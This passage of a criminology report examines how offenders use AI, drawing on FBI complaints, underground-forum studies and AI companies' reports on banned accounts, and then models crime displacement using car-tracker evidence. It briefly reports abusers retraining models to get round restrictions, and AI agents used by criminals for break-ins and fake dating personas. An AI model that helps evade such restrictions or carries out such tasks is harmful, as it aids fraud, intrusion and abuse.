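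The zero for ransomware is the least informative figure, because a firm whose files are locked cannot tell whether a language model wrote the code. Many firms also report no loss to the FBI, and the totals normally exclude lost business and repairs. They also omit reports made directly to FBI field offices.

### Conversations among criminals

Offenders know whether they used AI, and some discuss it in public. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied such discussions in CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having an AI system write a program from plain-language requests) and collected the whole thread around each matching post. After excluding threads started before November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, they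 had 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

That number overstates how much criminals talk about AI, because the search terms included "model" and "prompt", and a single passing use of a term was enough to include a thread. The researchers sorted the threads with a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar meanings. It produced 122 topics, of which they judged 11 to be about AI, and none of these drew more than 100 threads in a month. When they checked the program against six boards devoted to AI, they found it had left 43.7% of the threads without a topic. The topic counts are therefore better for following trends than for measuring volume.

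The main findings come from the researchers' reading of 3,203 threads: 300 drawn at random across forums and dates, 300 drawn across topics, and 2,603 that a language model had picked out as being about AI-assisted coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. About 80% of the model's picks were relevant, and they were longer and more detailed than the other threads. But anyone who uses an AI system to search for AI misuse risks being misled. Hughes and colleagues warn that the model's picks alone would have been wholly misleading, because they overrepresented coding and missed far more common uses.

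The common uses of AI were mostly in schemes that were already automated and earned little per unit, such as filling websites with text to collect advertising money, running social media bots, and selling machine-written e-books for perhaps a few hundred dollars a week. One user described turning scraped listings of local doctors into full sentences so that Google would not penalize the site for thin content.

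AI had also spread in romance scams and in "eWhoring", where the offender uses stock pictures and videos to pose as a woman selling sexual chat. Some offenders generated messages in bulk, and one reported answering victims in a cloned voice in real time. Others complained that customers had grown suspicious or had left for chatbots that offered companionship openly. Some were shifting to fewer, better-paying victims and giving each more personal attention.

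Hackers had gained less from AI. Beginners already had ready-made scripts that worked better than anything they could get from a chatbot, and experienced programmers mostly used AI instead of searching for error messages. The researchers found no serious malware for sale that contained a language model, and almost no discussion of using AI agents to run servers or launder money. They attribute this partly to the AI companies' refusals.

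The results do not fit well with the prediction that AI would help most where labour had been the limit. Bulk spam took hardly any labour per message before AI. Its senders were limited instead by filters at Google and the social networks, which catch repeated text. A language model can write the same advertisement in many different ways, so its main benefit to a spammer may be that it makes the filter a less capable guardian. An analyst who considers only the offender's effort and expenses would miss this effect, but the scoring procedure can capture it as a drop in the target's guardianship score.

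Open forums give a partial view because they leave out closed groups, and people with a profitable method have good reason to keep quiet. Forum discussion of fake voices and video in fraud against companies was mostly speculation about news stories, and Hughes and colleagues take this to mean that more professional groups commit such fraud. They also argue that if AI had transformed cybercrime, somebody would have been selling the tools or tutorials on the forums. This argument is persuasive for cheap tools that anyone could use, but less so for a gang that builds its own and doesn't want to share them.

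### Accounts that AI companies closed

The forum data end in December 2025, and AI agents have become much more capable since. The best later evidence comes from AI companies' reports on the users they ban.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used its model, Claude, to develop malware. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network). Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack, but that was changing. Anthropic gives each account a risk score based on the user's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the likely damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

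That rise doesn't mean the number of dangerous hackers grew by the same proportion. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, used Claude to grade part of the score, and acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Still, they report that users with low and middling skill were asking for help with live break-ins, whereas Hughes and colleagues found that beginners got little out of AI. The two studies overlap by nine months, so newer models explain only part of the disagreement. The rest probably comes from whom they observed, since Guru and colleagues studied people Anthropic caught misusing Claude, while Hughes and colleagues studied anyone who posted on a forum.

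Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Some involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and access keys that developers had left in by mistake. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That affiliate also copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. By the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues had seen almost no sign of agents being used this way.

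These attackers mostly chose victims because their systems were easy to break into, and worked out what the stolen data was worth afterwards. In the terms of the earlier checklists, they put accessibility before value. An attacker who can search for victims with almost no effort doesn't need to know in advance which ones are rich.

In the same cases, criminals also targeted access to AI itself, which the theory's users could have predicted but the 2019 forecasters had no reason to consider. Companies pay for AI models by usage and connect to them with secret keys. A thief can sell a stolen key or use it to run his own attacks, and the activity then appears to come from the key's owner. An AI account can therefore be worth stealing even with no money in it. Stolen keys closely fit a checklist that favours goods which are concealable, valuable and easy to sell. A Russian-speaking criminal who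 had previously attacked hotel booking and financial firms stole keys from one AI vendor, then tried much the same method on about thirty AI companies in four days.

Anthropic also describes the clearest case of AI replacing human labour in conversation. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three in four profiles were Claude playing a person. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, or roughly 94 messages per person. Users bought virtual coins to keep talking. The studio hired real people for what Claude could not do, such as live video calls. The break-even rule predicts this kind of operation when a reply costs next to nothing. Anthropic does not report how much the studio earned, so its profit is an inference.

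OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a more traditional operation. The network, probably based in the Cambodian border town of Poipet, used ChatGPT to translate messages, invent dating profiles and forge documents. It ran investment, romance, gambling and fake-police scams at the same time and may have reached hundreds of people. The scammers' messages mention victims who lost thousands of dollars. The network also used ChatGPT to advertise for "chatters", and some of its records suggest debt bondage and detention.

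In 2026, at least one scam network was still recruiting people to type messages. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficking victims as forced labour. Gangs that pay their workers little or nothing save less by replacing them, which may be one reason these groups have so far used AI more for translation and forgery than to replace staff. If so, cheaper labour makes less difference to cryptocurrency investment scams, the costliest kind of online fraud, than the theory suggests.

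Company reports are a highly selective record of misuse, because a company sees only its own users, catches only some of those who misuse its products, and publishes the cases it finds interesting. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian network after a tip from WhatsApp, so a similar network that WhatsApp missed might still be operating. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a grey zone, where tasks such as translating a text or building a website could be innocent or abusive. Fraud that consists of many small, polite translations is therefore easier to miss than a request for malware, so hacking is probably overrepresented in these reports.

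The companies also have an interest in appearing vigilant, and outsiders can check few of the cases. Microsoft provided some corroboration in July 2026, when it described a method of attacking people through hotel Wi-Fi that Anthropic had linked to a suspected Russian espionage group using Claude. But no AI company sees what people do with open-weight models on their own computers, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that some offenders use several models for different parts of an operation. A company that bans such an offender may see only one of those parts.

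Company reports reveal harms that no victim would report. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user who probably worked as a consultant for Mali's state intelligence service had Claude help build a system for monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards. The people under surveillance had no fraud to report and probably didn't know the system existed.

### Sexual images

Financial loss is the wrong measure of the harm done by sexual images. In 2025 the FBI received 214 AI-linked complaints about the sexual abuse or exploitation of children, about 3% of all its complaints of that kind. Losses in those cases totalled $9,866, or about $46 each, so ranking AI-enabled offences by losses would put these near the bottom.

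Neither that number nor the 355 AI-linked complaints from people under 18 is a count of images. One complaint can concern a single picture or thousands, and the AI may have written threats without making any pictures. The number of victims is certainly higher, because a child may never learn that an image exists, and if a classmate made it, the school may be the only one told.

The FBI also received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion, in which an offender threatens to publish sexual images, and referred more than 5,700 involving minors to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The FBI doesn't separate cases with real images from those with generated ones. People in their twenties filed the most complaints, about 22,000. The average loss was $115 for complainants under 20 and about $2,400 for those aged 60 or over, which suggests that offenders take what each victim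 can pay and find it worthwhile to threaten even people with little money.

AI comes up in 3.5% of harassment and stalking complaints, a higher share than for any other offence in the table except investment fraud (6.0%). The complaints don't record how AI was used, but fake images are an obvious possibility.

On the forums, Hughes and colleagues found people selling fake nudes to order as early as spring 2023. One seller charged $1 for a picture and $75 for ninety. At that price, an image is worth buying even if only the buyer will see it, as the theory predicts. The skill required fell further in early 2026, when users of Grok, the image generator built into the social network X, made sexualised images of real people without any special knowledge. Hughes and colleagues also cite research on communities of child abusers who retrain models themselves to get round restrictions. That activity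 leaves no trace in an AI company's records and may never prompt a complaint.

### How the predictions fared

The FBI did not record AI involvement in earlier years, so nobody can yet calculate how fast AI-linked complaints are growing. An indirect test is to compare how fast total complaints for each type of offence grew as AI use spread. The FBI publishes these figures for people aged 60 or over, whose complaints of all kinds rose by 37% between 2024 and 2025.

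| Offence, complainants aged 60 or over | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 23,252 | 48,064 | +107% |
| Government impersonation | 4,521 | 8,628 | +91% |
| Investment fraud | 9,448 | 16,926 | +79% |
| Employment fraud | 1,928 | 2,853 | +48% |
| Romance and similar fraud | 7,626 | 10,188 | +34% |
| Identity theft | 4,064 | 5,359 | +32% |
| Tech support fraud | 16,777 | 21,334 | +27% |

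The prediction about labour fails here as stated. It implied that romance fraud would grow much faster than phishing, which offenders send in bulk. Instead, phishing doubled, while romance fraud grew slightly more slowly than complaints in general. The phishing increase is somewhat suspect, because the figure was only 2,856 in 2023 and such a jump probably reflects changes in reporting or classification as well as in crime. That would not explain why romance fraud lagged behind complaints overall.

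A better defence of the claim that labour-intensive fraud surged is that the FBI records each complaint under only one offence. The Cambodian network used dating profiles to build trust before offering fake investments, so its victims may well be counted under investment fraud, which grew by 79%. If many of the new investment cases began as romances, labour-intensive fraud did surge, but the published figures don't show how many did.

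Identity theft grew more slowly than complaints overall, although it was also expected to grow quickly. But the category is broad, so a fall in one kind of identity theft could hide a rise in accounts opened under false names.

The evidence on the size of losses is mixed. Across all ages, complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 48% in 2025 and losses by 25%, so the average loss fell by about 16%, from roughly $139,000 to $117,000. The break-even rule predicts this pattern of more victims with smaller losses. Among people aged 60 or over, however, the average loss to investment fraud of all kinds rose by 7%, to about $208,000. Even the $117,000 average is more than 2,000 times the $50 threshold in the earlier example. The best support for the prediction comes from outside the FBI's data, from the dating apps and forum schemes that earn very little from each person.

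As expected, AI-forged invoices may have come before AI-run ransomware, but only by a small margin. The FBI recorded 135 AI-linked complaints of business email compromise and 16 of ransomware, about 0.5% of complaints in each category. This is weak evidence, because ransomware victims can see little of the attacker's methods. Fraud in which victims hand over the money themselves causes far larger reported losses than break-ins, but these figures give no sign that AI created the difference.

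The records best support the prediction about accessibility. The ShinyHunters affiliates targeted whoever had left a key exposed, and cheap fake nudes made anyone with an ordinary photograph a possible victim. Both cases come from sources that tend to report striking examples, so they show that the mechanism exists but not how common it is.

Several predictions remain untested because none of these sources records a victim's wealth, the size of a firm, or whether the maker of a sexual image knew the person in it. They also don't compare organisations that accept a voice or face as proof of identity with those that don't, or benefit agencies that check payroll records with those that accept scanned documents. Testing the predictions would require case files that record the amount lost, the identity check that failed, and the relationship between offender and victim. It would also require evidence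 of AI use that doesn't depend on the victim noticing it.

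## When blocked offenders switch and when they stop

Complaints, forum posts and banned accounts show what offenders did with AI, but seldom what they did after a bank or an AI company stopped them. Predicting what they will do next requires a theory of how offenders choose. If they will commit some crime regardless, a countermeasure can only change who suffers, but if they offend because a particular crime is easy and pays well, some will stop once it becomes harder or less profitable.

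### Why blocked crime does not simply move

Researchers trace the belief that displacement is inevitable to theories that the criminologist Barnes describes as "hydraulic", in which offenders act almost under compulsion and respond to each blocked opportunity by committing another crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12* describes two assumptions that could justify this belief. One is that the urge to offend builds up until it is released, but the manual finds no evidence for this. The other is that professional criminals and drug addicts need a fixed income from crime. But addicts use less when drugs are scarce, and a bank robber can live on less money, as other people do when their income falls.

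Several cases in the manual are difficult to reconcile with the idea that offenders are compelled to offend. New identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, and researchers who checked a range of "conceivable" alternative crimes found no sign that the fraudsters had switched to them. Australian banks installed extensive security against robbers, and robberies of corner shops, petrol stations and betting shops did not appear to rise. Many of the women who sold sex in Finsbury Park, in London, had seen it as a fairly easy way to make a living. The authorities made it harder by closing streets to kerb-crawlers and increasing policing, and these women seem to have given it up instead of moving.

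The manual is written to persuade, and one of its own examples is evidence against its argument. Drug dealers in New York moved from the kerb into the foyers of apartment buildings when police teams arrived. But people also see displacement where there is none. After police in Newport News, Virginia, shut down a street market in marijuana, some officers said that the dealers had moved to a nearby corner. Other officers checked and found that the dealers on that corner sold heroin, had been there before the marijuana market opened, and included nobody from it.

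The fixed-income assumption is more plausible for organisations than for individuals. A scam compound has to pay rent, guards and debts, and workers in debt bondage cannot decide to stop. A state's hackers have an assigned target, so if one method fails they will try another. For offenders like these, the older view may be close to the truth.

### What makes one offence a substitute for another

Cornish and Clarke (1987) set out the rational choice account in *Understanding Crime Displacement*. People offend to meet commonplace needs such as money, sex and excitement, and they choose among offences by their "choice-structuring properties", Cornish and Clarke's term for features such as the skill and time an offence takes, its risks and its rewards. A blocked offender switches only if another offence has properties that suit him, so two crimes that both bring in money may be poor substitutes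 for each other.

The account requires offenders to respond to effort and risk, but not to calculate well. They work from rumour, habit and what happened last time. Displacement requires this response too, because a burglar who ignored effort and risk would keep trying the locked door.

The table applies the idea to five offences that AI can assist. The entries are rough judgements, and someone who knows a particular group of offenders should replace them.

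| Offence | Skill needed | Time before any money arrives | Dealings with people | How the money arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringing a bank in a customer's cloned voice | Knowing the bank's questions, staying calm | Minutes to hours | Bank staff, by phone | Transfer to an account the gang controls |
| Sending a firm a forged invoice | Knowing who approves payments | Days to weeks | A few emails | Transfer to a business account |
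| Romance fraud | Patience, a consistent story | Weeks to months | Daily, intimate messages | Cryptocurrency, gift cards, transfers |
| Ransomware | Breaking into a network and spreading through it | Days to weeks | Negotiation in writing | Cryptocurrency |
| Blackmail with fake sexual images | Very little | Hours to days | Direct threats to a frightened person | Cryptocurrency, gift cards |

If one bank blocks a fraudulent caller, he can call another without changing anything in his row of the table. Forging invoices would also suit him fairly well, because he already has accounts that can receive stolen transfers. Ransomware would require skills he may lack. Blackmail requires the least technical skill, but some offenders who are willing to deceive a bank clerk would refuse to threaten a teenager.

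Offenders find it hard to adapt quickly, so when they change at all, they mostly change to something similar. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing therefore advises analysts to list the easiest changes for offenders before introducing a countermeasure, extend the measure to cover as many of them as possible, and monitor the rest.

Cornish and Clarke argue that offenders tend to specialise as long as opportunities, costs and benefits stay stable. AI models now change every few months, and the costs of many offences change with them, so offenders may have less reason to keep specialising.

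### A model of switching

A small model can turn these ideas into a forecast. Suppose 1,000 people would consider voice fraud against a bank. In a given month, 400 call a large bank (target A), 200 call a smaller one (target B), and 400 do something other than offend (the outside option). The large bank then installs a check that no caller can beat.

The simplest assumption is that A's callers split between the remaining choices in the same proportions as everyone else. B has 200 people and the outside option has 400, so a third of A's callers move to B and two-thirds stop. B's share rises from 20% to 33%, and the number of offenders falls from 600 to 333.

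Total harm rises only if an offence at B does more than three times the harm of one at A. If an offence does £1,000 of harm at A and £3,000 at B, the total before the check was £1 million, with £400,000 at A and £600,000 at B. Afterwards, there are 333 offences at £3,000 each, which again comes to about £1 million.

The result changes a great deal if few people find staying out of crime attractive. Suppose 60% choose A, 30% choose B and 10% choose neither. When A closes, B's share rises to 75%, so three-quarters of the blocked offending moves to B.

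| | Many stay out of crime | Few stay out of crime |
|---|---|---|
| Shares before: A, B, outside option | 40%, 20%, 40% | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| Shares after A closes: B, outside option | 33%, 67% | 75%, 25% |
| Share of people offending, before and after | 60%, 33% | 90%, 75% |
| Part of the blocked offending that moves | One third | Three quarters |
| Break-even harm ratio | 3 | 1.33 |

In general, if *b* is the share that chooses B and *o* the share that chooses the outside option, the fraction of blocked offending that moves to B is *b*/(*b* + *o*). The break-even harm ratio is the inverse of that fraction, or 1 + *o*/*b*. A's share doesn't affect the fraction, because it determines how many people the check blocks but not where they go. The fraction also stays the same if the check blocks only some of A's callers.

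When blocked offenders have several alternatives, the analyst multiplies the share of blocked offending that moves to each one by the harm per offence there. This matters when a few offenders switch to something much more harmful. If 5% of blocked fraudsters turned to an offence that did 20 times the harm, they alone would cancel the whole benefit of blocking the fraud.

We can use real cases to calculate how harmful the substitute crime must be, relative to the original, to wipe out the gain from prevention. At most about 6% of the motorcycle thefts that Germany's helmet laws prevented moved to cars, so a car theft would have had to do about 17 times the harm of a motorcycle theft. With Britain's steering locks, nearly all the theft moved to older cars, so stealing an older car would have had to do only about as much harm as stealing a car with a lock.

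The outside option is the least reliable number in the model, because nobody records the people who decide not to offend. If the analyst counts 10,000 potential offenders instead of 1,000, with the same 400 callers at A and 200 at B, the outside option grows to 9,400. The model then predicts that only 2% of the blocked offending will move, and the break-even ratio rises to 48. A sensible pool includes only people who have offended recently or have taken some step towards offending, such as buying a voice-cloning subscription. A better method is to estimate the fraction that moves from an earlier closure. If 100 callers stopped ringing one bank and 30 more than expected rang another, the fraction is 0.3, whatever the size of the pool.

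### Where proportional switching fails

Economists call the proportional assumption the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and its well-understood flaw is that it doesn't account for how similar the choices are. A's callers are much more likely to move to B than you would expect based on the general shares if B is another bank with the same kind of helpline, and much less likely if B is ransomware.

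A simple correction is to estimate the fraction *c* of blocked offenders who will consider only the close substitute, and to let the rest spread proportionally. The fraction that moves becomes *c* + (1 − *c*) × *b*/(*b* + *o*). In the first example, if half of the large bank's callers would only ever call banks, the share of blocked offending that moves rises from one-third to two-thirds, and the break-even ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. The analyst has to justify *c* with evidence about the offenders, such as how much of their equipment and knowledge would work on the other target.

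The model also assumes that B stays as attractive as it was, but newcomers may crowd it. Forum users in a study by Hughes and colleagues complained that fraud had become so common that fewer new victims were left, which would discourage further arrivals. B's managers may also notice the extra attacks and respond. Either would make proportional switching overstate displacement after the first few weeks.

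Countermeasures can also become less effective over time, because offenders learn. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cites Paul Ekblom's research on British post offices, which put up barriers to stop robbers from reaching over the counter. Some robbers switched to sledgehammers. They had little success because the barriers were strong enough, but a flimsier design might have worked for only a few months.

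The model also counts offenders without accounting for how many offences each one commits. A fraudster who earns half as much per call at the smaller bank may make twice as many calls. The harm ratio should therefore compare the harm an offender does in a month at each target, unless there is good reason to think offenders commit the same number of offences at both.

The model cannot produce a diffusion of benefits, because B can never lose offenders when A closes. Researchers have often observed such diffusion, which depends on what offenders can see.

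### Visible and hidden protection

A burglar who sees a barbed-wire fence may try the house next door. Because a silent alarm is hidden, he has to treat every house as if it might have one. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998) draws this contrast and applies it to cars. A visible precaution can have a negative externality, meaning a harm to people who had no part in the decision, by sending offenders to the neighbours, while a hidden precaution can protect the neighbours free of charge.

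Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, models a thief's decision to steal a car. The thief earns *B* if he delivers the car to a chop shop, which strips stolen cars for parts. He has probability *P* of failing and going to jail, which he would pay up to *J* to avoid. *C* is the money value of the time and trouble it takes him to find and take the car. He steals it if *B*(1 − *P*) − *JP* is at least *C*.

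An invented example shows why visibility matters. Let *B* be $1,000, *J* $20,000 and *C* $300, and let the chance of failure be 2% for an ordinary car and 30% for one with a hidden tracker. Stealing an ordinary car is worth $580 to the thief on average before subtracting *C*, so he steals it. He would expect to lose money by stealing a car with a tracker. If the trackers were visible instead, he would avoid those cars and keep stealing the others.

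If the thief cannot tell which cars have trackers, he faces the same average chance of failure with every car. With trackers in 2% of cars, that chance is 2.56% and a car is worth $462 to him. He continues, but thieves who need between $462 and $580 per car to make stealing worthwhile give up. With trackers in 5% of cars, a car is worth $286 and he stops stealing cars altogether. The 95% of owners without trackers are then as safe as those who bought them.

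### Car trackers in the United States

LoJack is a radio transmitter about the size of a deck of cards, which installers hide in one of many places in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. Cars with LoJack carry no sticker, so a thief cannot tell which cars have it. The system began in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 American markets by the end of 1994.

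Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, used this staggered spread to estimate LoJack's effect on theft. They followed 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, using data on local economic conditions, police numbers and the age of the population, according to *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study. Only about 2% of cars had the device five years after it arrived in a city. Thieves could not see the device, so any fall in total thefts benefited everyone.

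Car theft fell sharply in central cities after LoJack became available, and more modestly in the rest of the state. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports simple before-and-after falls of 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. The study it summarizes estimates that every three devices in a central city prevented one theft a year. In a city with 100,000 cars and 2% coverage, that would mean about 670 fewer thefts a year.

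Chop shops are the best explanation for why so few trackers have such a large effect. According to the slides, if 3% of cars have a tracker, a shop that handles 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one tracked car, and a shop that handles 100 has a 95% chance. Even at 2% coverage, the smaller shop's chance would be about 64%. One tracker can lead the police to the whole business, and in Los Angeles alone LoJack led to the break-up of 53 chop shops. An individual joyrider faces a much smaller risk.

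Ayres and Levitt also found that the rates of other crimes did not change appreciably. Together with the smaller fall in the rest of the state, this suggests that thieves weren't just moving to the suburbs or into burglary. But crime was changing fast in these years, and LoJack entered a city only after an agreement with the local police, so cities with LoJack may have differed from the others in ways the controls missed.

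People buy too little hidden protection because most of its benefit goes to others. LoJack's buyers received less than 10% of its total benefit, so people bought far too few devices, even though in high-crime areas one more device could bring society benefits worth up to 15 times its cost. Some of the private benefit was also unexpected. Ayres (2007) describes a night in a New Haven police car when officers tracked a "stolen" car to the home of its owner's cousin. The owner, who had bought the car used and did not know it had a tracker, was staging the theft for the insurance money.

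### Car trackers in Mexico

In Mexico the same device was effectively visible. Ford bought exclusive rights to it, fitted it free to certain new models in four states, and advertised which models had it, so thieves could identify equipped cars by model, such as the Ford Windstar.

Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, matched every theft reported to Mexican insurers from 1999 to 2004 with sales figures for each model, model year and state. Thieves might have moved to neighbouring states, so he could not use those states as an unaffected comparison. Instead, he compared thefts in each group of cars with earlier thefts in the same group. Ford charged the same price nationwide, so buyers had little reason to shop in another state for the tracker.

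| Cars | Thefts a year before | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with LoJack, in the four states | 247 | −119 (−48%) | 2 |
| The same models, in other states | 42 | +22 (+52%) | 5 |
| Other models, in the four states | 3,873 | −298 (−8%) | 236 |
| Other models, in other states | 824 | +42 (+5%) | 49 |

The extra 22 thefts amount to 18% of the 119 prevented. They were concentrated in the closest third of the states without LoJack, where the theft risk for these models rose by 156%. Changes farther away were too small to distinguish from chance. For thieves, the same Ford in a nearby state was a better substitute than a different car on the same street, probably because buyers of stolen parts wanted parts for those Fords.

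The 18% figure is uncertain because it covers only the displacement that Gonzalez-Navarro could detect. The estimates for other models are so imprecise that either group could include more displaced thefts than the 119 prevented, though thefts of other models in the four states might also have fallen by several hundred. His 2008 working paper concluded that thieves replaced most of the prevented thefts, which shows how much the estimate depends on method. Convictions for kidnapping and drug offences did not change. Theft convictions rose by about 10%, which could reflect chance, more arrests of car thieves or a move to other kinds of theft.

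Comparing Mexico with the United States provides the best evidence that the visibility of protection determines its effect on neighbours, but it is not a controlled test. Policing differed, more than half of Mexican vehicle thefts involved a gun, and LoJack in Mexico covered whole models at once. After the first year, Mexican owners had to pay about $100 to keep the service, and only 60% did, so thieves could no longer be sure that a particular Ford had a working tracker. Theft risk was 51% lower in the first year and 44% lower in the second. This suggests that uncertainty deterred thieves nearly as well as certainty, unless they did not know that the service could lapse.

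Visible protection may still benefit society even if it diverts some crime to unprotected targets. *Alarming Behavior*, a dissertation on burglar alarms, measures the extra risk that alarmed homes impose on homes without alarms, yet judges that alarms probably do more good than harm overall. Diversion also becomes harder as protection spreads, because fewer unprotected targets remain. A UK government report on vehicle crime notes that alarms, central locking and immobilisers seemed to have little effect at first, and that thefts began to fall sharply after 1993 as more of the country's cars had them.

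### Hiding protection from someone who can test it

A bank that wants to protect only itself should advertise its voice check. A regulator that wants to reduce fraud at all banks might instead announce that several banks have checks, without naming them. It might also help pay for the checks, since each bank would get only part of the benefit.

A hidden voice check is an imperfect copy of LoJack. A car thief discovers a tracker when the police arrive, but a fraudster abroad who runs into a voice check loses only that call, and he can place another for pennies. In the thief's formula, *J* is therefore close to zero for him, and only the lower chance of getting paid deters him. Hidden checks with coverage of 2% or 5% would then do very little for the other banks.

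Banks could make it harder for offenders to learn from testing their checks. Just as LoJack lets a thief drive away, a bank could politely accept a suspicious caller's instructions and then hold the payment. The caller would learn hours later that he had failed, but not whether the voice, the account or the amount had given him away. An AI company that refuses a request reveals its safeguard immediately. However, delayed responses inconvenience honest customers who are wrongly flagged.

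### Whether AI makes switching easier

A blocked offender has to learn a new method, find new victims, win their trust and get paid. AI clearly makes the first two easier. Hughes and colleagues observe that shared language strongly shapes criminal markets, and expect that better translation could give offenders access to more victims, customers and workers. A gang that finds British banks too difficult could try Polish ones without hiring a Polish speaker. AI systems can also write a new script, explain how firms approve invoices, and search the internet for the next weak target.

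In the model, this raises B's share at the expense of the outside option. If easier switching changed the first example's shares from 40%, 20% and 40% to 40%, 40% and 20%, the fraction of blocked offending that moves would double from one-third to two-thirds, and the break-even harm ratio would fall from 3 to 1.5. A countermeasure that passed a cost-benefit test in 2022 could therefore fail the same test now, even if it blocked as many attacks.

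AI may also make the outside option, legal work that uses the same skills, less attractive. From the middle of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found growing anxiety on criminal forums about AI taking legitimate programming jobs. One user complained that freelance web development no longer paid, because anyone with a chatbot could claim to be a professional. If that work becomes scarce, a blocked offender with coding skills has less to go back to. But some people who had posed as women selling sexual chat have moved into legal work, selling automation services to agencies that manage performers on OnlyFans, a subscription site.

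The argument against easy switching is that code and language were never the main obstacles. Hughes and colleagues describe a theory in which a criminal business must overcome barriers to entry, find a way to grow, get through bottlenecks and avoid defenders before competition finally limits it. AI lowers the barriers to entry, but the dull work of administration, customer management and cashing out (turning stolen credit into spendable money) is a major bottleneck. Hughes and colleagues found no market on the forums for AI tools that cash out.

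Trust is equally hard to automate. Someone moving from spam to bank fraud needs people who will lend him accounts and not keep the money, and he finds them through reputation. Forum members already resent users who post chatbot text to look like experts, so AI may be making reputation harder to earn. Newcomers also learn their trade from other people. Hughes and colleagues argue that newcomers value the companionship and sense of identity as much as the instructions, which is one reason chatbots sold as hacking tutors have had little success.

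Many forum users thought AI helps most when a person knows what to ask for and can spot mistakes. One member hesitated to use an AI-assisted attack for real because he didn't know whether it worked. Judging by Anthropic's later cases, lack of skill limits offenders less than it did when the forum data ended in December 2025. An offender switching from one kind of hacking to another now needs much less knowledge of his own than he did a year ago.

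Cashing out does not appear to have changed in a comparable way. The thief still needs a bank, a cryptocurrency exchange or a courier to move the money, and any of them can refuse or report him. AI should therefore increase switching most between victims who pay in the same way, such as the customers of two banks, and least between offences that bring in money in different ways. A spammer who earns advertising revenue could use a chatbot to write convincing fake invoices, but he would still have no ready way to launder a $200,000 transfer.

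If this is right, a countermeasure at the point of payment leaves offenders fewer easy alternatives than one at the point of contact. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing uses the term "broad-spectrum" for measures that defeat an offender's likely variations as well as his current method. A voice check stops cloned voices, while a one-day hold on large first payments to an unfamiliar account can stop the money whether the victim believed a cloned voice, a forged invoice or a fake lover. If every bank adopts the hold, A and B both become harder. Offenders could still avoid it by persuading victims to pay in cryptocurrency.

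## How often crime prevention has displaced crime

Data on a new countermeasure's effect is rarely available, so the natural starting point for a forecast is how earlier countermeasures turned out. The most often quoted figures come from *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009) by Guerette and Bowers, who found displacement in 26% of their observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%. These figures are easy to misread as the share of crime that moved.

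### What the 26% counts

Guerette and Bowers began with more than 200 evaluations of measures such as locks, cameras and street closures. They could check for displacement or diffusion in 102 of these, often several times, because one evaluator might have data on three neighbouring areas or four types of crime. This produced 574 observations, although the published breakdown adds up to 572. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence in each observation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion.

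| What changed | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The 26% measures how often reviewers saw signs of displacement, not how much crime moved. A few extra burglaries in the next street could count as one observation of displacement, and so could the move of an entire drug market. For example, if 100 projects each prevented 1,000 crimes, and 26 of them each pushed 300 crimes elsewhere while the rest pushed none, then 7,800 of the 100,000 prevented crimes would have moved, or about 8%.

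Guerette and Bowers could compare the amount of crime that moved with the amount prevented in only 13 evaluations, and only for moves between places. They used the weighted displacement quotient, which relates the change in crime next to a project to the change inside it. Where crime did move, less of it moved than the project had prevented. Diffusion, in which crime also falls in nearby areas, was slightly more common than displacement.

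The near tie between 26% and 27% is weaker evidence than it looks, because chance alone would produce roughly equal numbers of apparent displacement and diffusion cases. Crime in any neighbourhood rises in some years and falls in others, whatever happens nearby. A reviewer may record a chance rise as consistent with displacement and a chance fall as consistent with diffusion. *Appendix A* warns that many of the evaluations had designs too weak for a confident verdict.

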